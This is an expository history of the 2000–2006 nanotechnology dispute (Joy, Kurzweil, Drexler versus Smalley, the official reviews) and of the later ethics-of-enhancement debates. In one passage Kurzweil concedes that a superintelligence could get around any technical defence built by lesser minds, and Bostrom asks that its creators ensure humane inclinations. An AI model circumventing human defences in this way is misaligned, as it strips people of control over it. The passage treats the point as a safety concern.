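Another commenter quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, at about the time he changed his mind. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and would gladly give them his old ideas if someone would pay at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. But he said humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and Moore's law "goes on ticking".

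## The public dispute over nanotechnology, 2000–2006

The Extropians and their allies had argued about replicators and superintelligence mostly among themselves. In April 2000 *Wired* magazine brought the subject to a much larger audience when it published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) might make humans extinct. He counted intelligent machines as robotics. He also worried about human enhancement, because genetic engineering might divide people into unequal species and people who moved their minds into machines might not remain human.

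Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines. In a draft of Kurzweil's next book, Joy read an argument that humans might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. He found it persuasive, then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought he could easily have been the next target, but he still considered the argument on its merits.

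Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it reassuring, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 another physicist told him that circuits with single molecules as components were now practical. Joy concluded that personal computers could be a million times more powerful by 2030 and that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He gave too little support for the prediction about assemblers, since the molecules in such circuits switch currents and do not build anything.

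### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas someone who knew how to make a replicator might need neither. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which Joy thought would make them harder to control.

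The argument is stronger for copying a replicator than for inventing one. The first assembler would probably need a large team and expensive equipment, so for a while governments could watch for it much as they do for bomb programmes. Individuals would become dangerous once designs and working machines had spread.

Joy considered and rejected two ways to escape the danger. Leaving the Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler's active shields might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere they were supposed to protect. Joy thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

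Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took an enormous effort to create but would be easy for others to copy, so the United States was safer if it did not create them. International conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy wanted a similar system for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with inspections of companies and computer networks, new protection for trade secrets, and an oath for scientists, who would have to report violations even if doing so ended their careers. He admitted that the inspections would be on an unprecedented scale and would reduce privacy.

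The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Countries that complied gave up weapons, but their biologists continued to study dangerous microbes, whereas Joy wanted to restrict research itself, in fields where he acknowledged that military and commercial work are hard to separate.

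### Replies from Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute

Kurzweil did not think Joy had exaggerated the dangers. Joy quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving them. But Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about the remedy, objecting to broad relinquishment for much the same reasons Drexler had given against a ban, and adding that it would push the work underground. He proposed giving up only narrow categories of technology, such as machines able to replicate in the wild, and spending far more on defences.

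Kurzweil's fullest reply was *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which described GNR as three overlapping revolutions, first in biotechnology, then in nanotechnology, and then in "robotics", by which he mainly meant AI at and beyond the human level. Each later technology would help with the dangers of the one before. Nanotechnology could fight engineered viruses, and AI could fight hostile replicators. Kurzweil conceded that this pattern ended with AI, because a superintelligence could find a way around any purely technical defence designed by less intelligent minds. Bostrom had used much the same asymmetry to argue for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, whereas Kurzweil mostly treated the order as something to predict.

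Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, since antivirus software had contained them well enough for the internet to flourish. But Joy had already noted that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network. The owner can reinstall the software and programmers can learn from the attack, whereas a defence against grey goo might have to work the first time.

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, also recommended a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines would carry no instructions and would receive each step from a central transmitter. Anyone who noticed a problem could turn off the transmitter, and a stray machine would have no instructions to follow.

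The Foresight Institute had begun work on safety rules before Joy's essay appeared. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related research body, and the resulting guidelines were public by June 2000. Their first principle was that developers must not build artificial replicators able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

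Under the Foresight Institute's rules, designers should also discourage evolution, keep records of what a system had copied and make each device depend on an artificial "vitamin", as Drexler had suggested. If a replicator did carry its own blueprint, they should encrypt it so that a single copying error would scramble the whole plan and the mutant would fail instead of working slightly differently. Industry would largely regulate itself, perhaps with cheaper insurance for companies that complied.

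The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt drew the guidelines as a flowchart to show what they covered and what they left out. The first question was whether a system replicated. If it did not, almost anything was acceptable as long as it was healthy for workers, the public and the environment and did not threaten national security. If it did, the next question was whether it replicated in a controlled environment.

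These are sensible precautions against accidents, but someone who wants a weapon would leave them out. There was also nothing yet to apply them to. Biologists could already do the experiments when they agreed rules for recombinant DNA in 1975, but no one could test whether a scrambled blueprint would stop a replicator, because no such replicator existed. A 2004 version from the Foresight Institute let organisations score their own compliance, and Jacobstein (2006) still called the text a draft in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

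### What the government meant by nanotechnology

In 2000 the American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the initiative coordinated research funded by federal agencies but did not award grants itself. The NNI officially defined nanotechnology as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that used the special properties of matter at that size. Much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics fitted this definition, so researchers such as chemists making nanotubes now worked in nanotechnology, even if they had never heard of Drexler.

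Richard Smalley of Rice University was the initiative's best-known scientific supporter. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-like carbon molecules. *MIT Technology Review* assured readers that his predictions were not the ravings of a trendy "futurist".

Smalley had a practical reason to keep his distance from Drexler, because voters might not want to fund nanotechnology if they believed it might destroy the biosphere. In October 2000 he said that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the field, a remark Drexler later quoted back at him. The Foresight Institute claimed that Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for government funding after Joy's essay. That may explain his tone and timing, but he had made the same technical objections in 1997, before the initiative or the essay existed.

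Drexler's ideas also helped win support for the initiative. The New Atlantis (2004) contrasted the modest aims of Mark Modzelewski, who led a nanotechnology business group and dismissed Drexler's "fantasies", with what politicians thought they were funding. In its view, lawmakers discussing the industrial potential of nanotechnology had molecular manufacturing in mind, not products such as stain-resistant trousers.

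### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley gave the keynote at the Foresight Institute's 1997 conference, where Gubrud presented his paper on arms races. Afterwards Smalley explained his doubts to Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He argued that when a new atom joins a structure, 10 or 20 nearby atoms take part in the reaction, and each can move in three directions. With 20 atoms, that makes 60 separate motions to control.

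Smalley developed the point in "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", a *Scientific American* article of September 2001 from which Finney posted extracts to the Extropians list. He argued that complete control would require a separate manipulator for each atom, all working in a region about a nanometre across. The manipulators would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. Even if each were only half a nanometre wide, four would fit above a square nanometre of surface, and by his account ten or more would be needed. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator may not let go in the right place. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

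Smalley's argument supported only part of his conclusion. As Freitas and Merkle point out, both objections concern mechanosynthesis, another term for Drexler's positional assembly. Neither concerns self-replication, which bacteria achieve without such fingers.

Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal in 2001. In April 2003 he sent Smalley an open letter, and in July a second asking whether Smalley had changed his mind. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the first letter in December with Smalley's reply, Drexler's counter-reply and Smalley's final response. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange, which became the standard record of the dispute.

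Drexler first answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules, not loose atoms. Because the atoms in a molecule are bonded together, moving the molecule moves them all, and the bonds limit where each can go. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping every atom, and he thought assemblers could too.

An illustration printed with the letters shows how Drexler expected to keep atoms from sticking to the tool that places them. The tool carries a carbon atom attached by a double bond. The machine pushes this atom into a strained part of the workpiece, where it forms new bonds. It then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls the tool away to break the other half. The carbon stays on the workpiece because the twist has weakened its bond to the tool. This reasonably answers the claim that release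 is impossible in principle, but it is only one theoretical reaction, and a builder would need many that work in practice.

Some experimental evidence also came from Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho of Cornell University, who in 1999 had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry single carbon monoxide molecules to iron atoms on a silver surface and bond them there. The experiment shows that fingers are sometimes thin enough and not too sticky, but it provides little evidence about building a machine, because Lee and Ho worked at a very low temperature and formed one bond at a time.

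### Enzymes, water and a very short list

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes and agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. In 1997 he had told Pescovitz that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". But he now asked where the assembler would get its enzymes, how it would choose the right one and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could not make anything unstable in water. Living things, he noted, do not make crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He concluded that such a machine could build with something like wood, flesh and bone, but could not make a laser or a fast computer memory.

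So Drexler seemed to face a choice between using water, which would limit his machine to a narrow range of products, and working without it, which would require a kind of chemistry that, according to Smalley, had eluded scientists for centuries.

Drexler rejected the choice. He had mentioned enzymes only to show that precise chemistry does not need fingers. His factories would contain no enzymes, cells or roaming nanobots. Conveyors would bring molecules together in a vacuum or another controlled setting, and nearby chemical groups would do some of what a solvent or catalyst does in ordinary chemistry. Two molecules held in the right position would collide in that position more than a trillion times a second, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions.

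Smalley was wrong that controlled synthesis depends on water, at least as a general rule. Organic chemists routinely use other solvents, and manufacturers grow diamond films and silicon from gases. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reports that Drexler cited the chemist Alexander Klibanov, who had shown that some enzymes work in non-aqueous media. In a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse his argument about water.

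Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions and the arm controls only a few. Drexler had advised changing the conditions or building something else in such cases. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing reason to think the list of conditions and products that worked would be anything but "a very, very short list".

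Reliability shows why the length of this list matters. Chemists are usually pleased if 99 per cent of their molecules react correctly at each step. After 100 steps, 37 per cent would still be right, but after 1,000 only about one in 23,000 would be. If a part needs a million steps and the builder wants a 90 per cent chance of a perfect one, the error rate must satisfy

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9,

so *p* is about one in 10 million. A factory could tolerate more errors by testing small blocks, throwing away bad ones and including spare parts. Drexler had calculated in *Nanosystems* that suitable reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer. But how many suitable reactions exist is a question for chemists with working equipment, and in 2003 neither man could answer it.

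Smalley ended by describing essays that schoolchildren near Houston had written before one of his talks. Nearly half of the 30 he read assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, but the children's worry has no bearing on whether the machines can work.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing thought Drexler had won. The Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* reprinted a statement in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology emphasised Smalley's admission that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. Drexler did have the stronger argument about fingers and water, but he had not shown what most chemists wanted to know, which was whether anyone could build an assembler.

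### Factories without free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. They expected molecular manufacturing to work and worried about the consequences of its use, including arms races, economic disruption and oppression. They favoured early development under international administration, with technical limits on what each factory could make. Drexler's "leading force" would have handed out limited assemblers for a similar purpose.

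The centre also broke grey goo down into its parts, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A runaway replicator would have to:

- move through the environment
- keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell
- carry a complete blueprint and a computer to read it
- break down whatever it found into usable raw materials
- turn those materials into new machines.

The tiny fabricators in a factory need to contain only the last of these. The factory can get purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and a fabricator removed from it would do nothing.

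Phoenix and Drexler made this the basis of "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that factories like those in *Nanosystems* would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of free-living replicators, so engineers would have no commercial reason to build the swarms. Someone might still build grey goo deliberately, but doing so would be difficult and offer little military advantage over other weapons. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article about the paper, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition.

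Drexler was partly responsible for that fear, since the quick-spreading "bacteria" in Joy's essay came from *Engines of Creation*. The argument removes most of the risk of accidental goo, but not the risk of Gubrud's arms race, which required only factories that could make more factories. If each factory took 10,000 seconds to produce another, as *Nanosystems* suggested, one could become 256 in about 22 hours, as long as someone kept supplying materials and power.

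### The official reviews

In Britain, a comment by Prince Charles in 2003 set off newspaper headlines about grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Many participants at an early workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some worried more about nanotubes and other tiny particles, which might damage health in unexpected ways.

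The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004. It used the plural "nanotechnologies" because the various activities had only small size in common. It recommended research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, regulation to control people's exposure to them, and public debate. The working group found no evidence for self-replicating machines in the peer-reviewed literature, and no interest in them from mainstream science or industry. Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution* quoted one panel member calling grey goo "science fiction".

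The report gave regulators good advice about products already in factories and shops. It was weaker as a judgement on Drexler's physics, because scientists' lack of interest in an idea does not show that it is impossible. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) dismissed grey goo as improbable but allowed that "radical nanotechnology" might still bring great benefits.

The American review came from a 2003 law that required the National Research Council to examine the NNI every three years. The first review also had to consider whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when a crystal grows. The National Research Council noted that manufacturers already made complex materials such as semi-permeable membranes this way, so on a literal reading the answer was clearly yes, but that did not settle whether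 Drexler's positional assembly was feasible.

The committee discussed his proposal anyway. It found that people could calculate the performance of such manufacturing systems in theory but could not reliably predict which reactions would work, how often errors would occur, or how fast and efficient the systems would be. It also could not identify the best route to building them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. The Drexler–Smalley exchange had left similar questions open, and the committee's judgement seems the fairest of the official ones. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the call for proof-of-principle studies and did not appear to object to the committee's description of the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis".

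### A subject with a bad name

By 2006, no official body had shown that molecular manufacturing was impossible, but it had become an awkward subject for ambitious scientists. Researchers could get funding for nanotubes, coatings or drug delivery without mentioning assemblers, and mentioning them was unlikely to help. Smalley, the most prominent critic, had died in October 2005. Drexler had already given up on the word "nanotechnology", which he had popularised, and called his goal "molecular manufacturing".

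Supporters later preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing", and some turned to narrower problems in chemistry. Randall's paper for a technology roadmap (2007, in *Working Group Proceedings*) described building in an ultra-high vacuum or with highly purified solvents. A surrogate atom or molecule would cover each binding site and keep it unreactive until the builder removed the surrogate. This would help prevent the unwanted reactions that Smalley had worried about. But few scholars followed the larger argument about how such manufacturing would affect the world, and academic work on it almost stopped during the 2010s.

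## The ethics of human enhancement, 2002–2009

While nanotechnology was becoming an awkward subject for scientists, philosophers and people in government were taking up human enhancement. In December 2001 people from American government, universities and industry met at a workshop on how new technologies might improve human abilities. Mihail Roco, who advised the National Science Foundation on nanotechnology, and the sociologist William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). The foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored it.

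The converging technologies were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, soon known as NBIC. Cells, materials and electronic circuits all depend on structures a few nanometres across, so tools that worked at that scale might help every field at once. Cognitive science would explain how people think, and the other fields would provide ways to help them think better. Roco used "nanotechnology" in the government's broad sense, so the plan did not depend on assemblers.

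According to CNET, the workshop's themes included expanding human cognition, improving health and strengthening national security. Some critics doubted the promises, and others worried that very clever robots or genetically modified organisms might do more harm than good. In *ConvergingTechnologies*, a July post to the Extropians list, Davis (2002) linked to the report and admitted that he had read only the titles. The titles would have looked familiar to him, because *Extropy* had covered the same mix of subjects since 1988. Roco and Bainbridge gave much less attention to catastrophe than Drexler or Bostrom had, and treated convergence mainly as an opportunity.

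### Transhumanists and bioconservatives

*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), which introduces a collection edited by Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, describes a "biopolitical fault line" between transhumanists and bioconservatives. Bioconservatives thought people should not substantially alter human biology or the human condition. Various groups tried to find a position in between.

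The bioconservatives had more political influence. One of them, Leon Kass, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up in 2001. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the philosopher Michael Sandel were members.

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the council discussed the use of biotechnology to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It thought that even a drug without side effects could make an athlete's performance less her own. The drug may improve her without her understanding or doing anything, whereas if she trains, she understands how her own effort made her faster. The council also worried that drugs might make people feel happy when nothing in their lives justified it.

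The argument about effort covers fewer cases than it seems to. A student who takes a memory drug still has to read the textbook, and may use her better memory to attempt a harder one. The argument about happiness is stronger. Someone who takes a pill and feels content in a miserable job has lost a good reason to leave it. Bostrom had raised much the same problem in 1997 about machines that could rewire themselves.

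Kass went further in his own writing and predicted that complete mastery of human nature would end in "utter dehumanization", as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replied that the rulers in Huxley's novel deliberately stunt most people's minds. It also rejected Kass's appeal to respect for the nature people have been given, because cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too.

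Both replies are good, but Bostrom relied on individual choice to prevent a Brave New World, and people can end up alike even when no dictator forces them to. Parents who dislike a concentration drug may still give it to their daughter if most of her classmates take it. Hanson had described a harsher version among uploads, where competition selects for those willing to work hardest.

### Fukuyama on equality

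In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy depends on a belief that all humans share something, which he called "Factor X", that entitles them to equal respect. Factor X is what remains after one ignores a person's skin colour, class, looks and talents, and he thought it came from human nature as a whole rather than from any single ability such as reason. If engineers changed that nature in some people, the basis for equal respect might disappear.

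Bostrom answered by distinguishing dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people already have in very different amounts. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. He also did not think that respecting them would leave less respect for everyone else, since Western societies had extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

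That history is less comforting than Bostrom suggests, because the excluded groups had the same capacities all along and the people who excluded them were wrong, whereas Fukuyama was worried about real differences. But people already differ enormously in intelligence, and modern societies give the same basic rights to a physicist and to someone with a severe intellectual disability, so equal rights don't depend on everyone having similar abilities.

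Whether enhanced people would respect those rights is a separate question. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wanted to classify inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They feared it could create a new species that might enslave or slaughter existing humans, or that existing humans might attack first. Bostrom expected a continuum of modified people rather than two species. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already join forces against the shortest 10 per cent, but they do not.

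Height is a poor comparison for a very large difference in power, because tall people still need short ones as workers, customers and neighbours. Bostrom did consider beings capable of taking over the planet. He said anyone who created one would have to make sure it had humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not launching it.

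### Designed children and unbidden ones

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) because of how it might affect the child. He accepted that parents already shape their children through upbringing, but a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject some of it, which she cannot do with her genes. If her parents chose her talents before she was born, he thought, she might find it hard to see her life as her own, and she could never have an equal relationship with the people who had designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because one can assume that the child would consent.

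Bostrom replied that nobody chooses her own genes, so a designed child has as much choice as any other. He added that she may have more, since health, intelligence and self-control give a person more options overall. He also recalled that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would suffer severe psychological damage on learning how they were conceived.

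He was right about the amount of choice, but Habermas objected to who had made the choice. A woman who learns that her father planned her musical talent may feel differently about it than a woman who got hers by chance. IVF is imperfect evidence here because the parents were not choosing traits. The objection is strongest against choosing narrow traits, such as a gift for the violin, and weakest against choosing general ones, such as a good memory, which is useful whatever the child decides to do.

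Sandel rejected the argument from autonomy for the same reason as Bostrom. In his 2004 essay "The Case Against Perfection", he objected instead to a drive for mastery. Parents who regard a child as a gift accept qualities they did not choose, an attitude he called "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William May. He thought enhancement would erode this attitude. He also thought it would weaken solidarity, because successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share their rewards with the less fortunate.

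The philosopher Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that wanting a good thing for a child is not the same as wanting mastery. A father who wants his daughter to be free of asthma may want her to breathe easily without wanting control for its own sake. The argument about solidarity also exaggerates how much luck would disappear. A woman whose parents paid to enhance her genes would not have earned them, since she was lucky to have parents who could pay.

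### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) offered a more general reply in *The Reversal Test*. They had noticed that people gave many different reasons for thinking greater intelligence would turn out badly. It might make people bored, competitive or better at inventing weapons. One critic thought it would benefit nobody if everybody had it, just as a place at Oxford would confer no status if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord suspected that at least some of these judgements came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

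One piece of evidence came from Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered them six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord admitted that a single study like this might have other explanations, and relied on the large number of similar results.

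Their test works as follows when someone objects to a safe and affordable way of raising intelligence:

1. She judges that a small increase in average intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her whether a small decrease would make things better.
3. If she says yes, her view is consistent, however unusual. She thinks people are too clever.
4. If she says no, she believes that the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and just below it.
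5. On most curves very few points are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humans happened to be at one. She now has to explain why they are. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The burden of proof shifts to a critic of enhancement only if she rejects changes in both directions. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that Sandel may not bear this burden, because he seemed to think that parents should control their children less than they already do. The burden falls more clearly on the President's Council. In *Beyond Therapy*, it worried about much longer lives, said it would not want to shorten present ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not explain why lifespan should stay where it is.

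Someone can meet the burden. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, cars and doorways would no longer fit, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain. Staying the same height is sensible because the transition has costs and no obvious benefits. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord considered four possible explanations and rejected them all:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** But it did so for life on the savannah, where nobody needed to read.
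- **The transition would be too expensive.** Schools might have to rewrite their courses, but they do this anyway, and the benefits would be permanent.
- **The consequences are too uncertain.** Unexpected results can be good as well as bad, and cleverer people might prevent pandemics and other disasters.
- **We have no duty to create people with better lives, or to turn ourselves into different people.** But existing people would benefit from cleverer doctors and scientists, and nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

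### Poison in the water

The replies about cost and risk still depend on weighing vague quantities, so the bias might return there. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised the double reversal test. Their example starts with an average intelligence of 100 on some scale.

1. A poison that no one can remove gets into the water supply and will lower the average to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Using it keeps the average at 100, and nearly everyone would agree that people should use it.
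2. Years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, the average will rise to 105. Should they put more poison in the water to keep it at 100? Nearly everyone would say no.
3. But then 105 must be at least as good as 100, all things considered. Giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned leads to the same 105, so there is a strong case for doing that too.

The burden of proof then shifts to anyone who would use the therapy and would not restore the poison, but still opposes enhancement. She can no longer simply appeal to the risks or transition costs of a cleverer population, because she accepted the same ones in the poisoned world. She has to show that the two ways of reaching 105 differ in their consequences. People who had used the therapy for years might be more comfortable with it, but Bostrom and Ord thought this effect too small to matter.

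One weakness is that people may refuse to poison the water because poisoning is horrible, rather than because they prefer 105. Bostrom and Ord were asking only about consequences, but not everyone can put the horror aside. Asking instead whether people should be glad or sorry when the poison fades avoids this problem. Most people would surely be glad.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen later defended a kind of conservatism that makes the bias harder to diagnose. He thought people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who feels this way about human nature is not making a mistake about consequences. But few people would want to preserve the poisoned population's existing level of intelligence for its own sake.

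A separate concern is that enhancement would increase inequality if only rich people could afford it. Bostrom and Ord would respond by asking whether it would be good for rich people to suffer slight brain damage instead. Someone who says no has to explain why rich people's present intelligence is best for society. Bostrom and Ord conceded in a footnote that the test works less well for people of average welfare, because a change in either direction would increase inequality. They also thought that governments could reduce unequal access by providing enhancements through public health care.

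The test's most important limit is that it gives a less definite answer about large changes. Bostrom and Ord noted that a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. They suggested repeating the poison story many times, with the average rising a little after each disaster, and asking at which point anyone would want to stop. But the fiftieth rise is much harder to judge than the first, because by then the people involved would be very unlike us. The test therefore makes a strong case for modest enhancement but a much weaker one for the posthuman future that transhumanists wanted.

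### Improving on evolution

People often distrust enhancement because bodies are complicated and doctors make mistakes even when treating disease. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, thought there was some truth in this. They compared evolution to a great engineer and asked why, if a proposed enhancement is such a good idea, humans have not already evolved that way. They called this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and identified three kinds of satisfactory answer.

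Evolution made tradeoffs suited to an environment that no longer exists. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could be fatal. In a rich country, a drug that gave people more mental energy and made them burn more calories would be attractive for both effects.

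*Value discordance* arises because evolution favours whatever spreads genes, while people also care about other things. Contraception, for example, is disastrous for spreading genes, but most people find it very useful. Similarly, a mediocre mechanic could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rainwater without being a better engineer than BMW's designers.

*Evolutionary restrictions.* Evolution may be unable to produce some useful traits. Suppose a trait requires three particular mutations, each harmful without the others. If each occurs in one birth in 100 million, all three will occur together in one birth in 10²⁴, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. A genetic engineer who knew which mutations were needed could make all three at once.

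If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Stimulants that reduce sleep are a doubtful case. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

This is a more practical tool than the reversal test, because it distinguishes between enhancements. It is also easy to misuse, because nobody has observed the ancestral environment in detail and an inventive person can usually think of some tradeoff that has changed. Bostrom and Sandberg said that passing the challenge only removes a general reason for suspicion, and that researchers still have to test whether a particular drug works and is safe. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021) and linked the wisdom of nature to the common intuition that treating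 disease is acceptable but enhancement is suspect.

### Cleverer but no kinder

Bostrom and Ord had argued that the threats to civilisation might be a strong reason to enhance intelligence as soon as possible. In 2008 the philosopher Ingmar Persson and Savulescu came close to the opposite conclusion, although Savulescu was a prominent supporter of enhancement and not a bioconservative.

Persson and Savulescu started from the claim that technology had outgrown human morality. People evolved to care about small groups, but now possess weapons that could destroy the world. Only a few states had such weapons in the middle of the twentieth century, but in the twenty-first, biology, nanotechnology or AI would give perhaps millions of people the means to cause such destruction. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give people these means sooner. Unless people also became more altruistic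 and just, the result might be catastrophic.

Some invented numbers show why they were so worried. Suppose that each person able to destroy civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of trying and succeeding in any year. If 1,000 people have the means, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people do, it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To bring the risk back down to 0.1 per cent, the chance per person has to fall about a thousandfold. Making the average person somewhat kinder would not be enough, because the danger comes from a tiny minority who want to do harm. These people are also the least likely to volunteer for treatment. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu thought moral enhancement should be compulsory if it became safe and effective. They had in mind drugs, genetic changes and other biological methods, as well as traditional moral education.

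The British philosopher John Harris, another supporter of enhancement, replied that biological moral enhancement threatened freedom, because there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing. He also thought that reasoning and education were the best means of moral improvement, and that humanity needed more scientific progress to deal with the dangers it faced. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe his worry as being about delays to life-saving progress. They add that a delay would also hold back moral enhancement, which needs a great deal of research before anyone can use it. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged the need for that research.

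Harris's point about freedom has some force against changing everyone's brain, but less against stopping a would-be mass murderer, whose freedom most people are happy to restrict. He also seems too confident in reasoning, since Theodore Kaczynski had been a gifted mathematician and plenty of people know what is right and do something else. His point about progress is better, because the cleverer scientists in the example would also work on vaccines and detectors, which might lower each attacker's chance of success. Whether cognitive enhancement is dangerous therefore depends on whether it helps defence more than attack. Drexler had faced the same uncertainty about replicators and shields.

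It is also unclear what a drug meant to make people more moral would do. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that calling a change in behaviour "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what acting morally is. Alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could also make people more moral by the standard he attributes to Persson and Savulescu. A drug that makes people trusting and agreeable may make them kinder to strangers but also more obedient to a bad government.

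### Nordmann's "if and then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who had drafted the European Commission's 2004 response to the converging technologies report, thought that much of this literature should not exist. In his 2007 article "If and Then", he criticised writers on nanotechnology and enhancement for turning improbable events into urgent decisions. They would argue, for example, that *if* brain implants could greatly increase intelligence, *then* society must decide who will get them. Nordmann thought that ethical concern was scarce, and that philosophers were wasting it on imaginary technologies while real ones needed attention.

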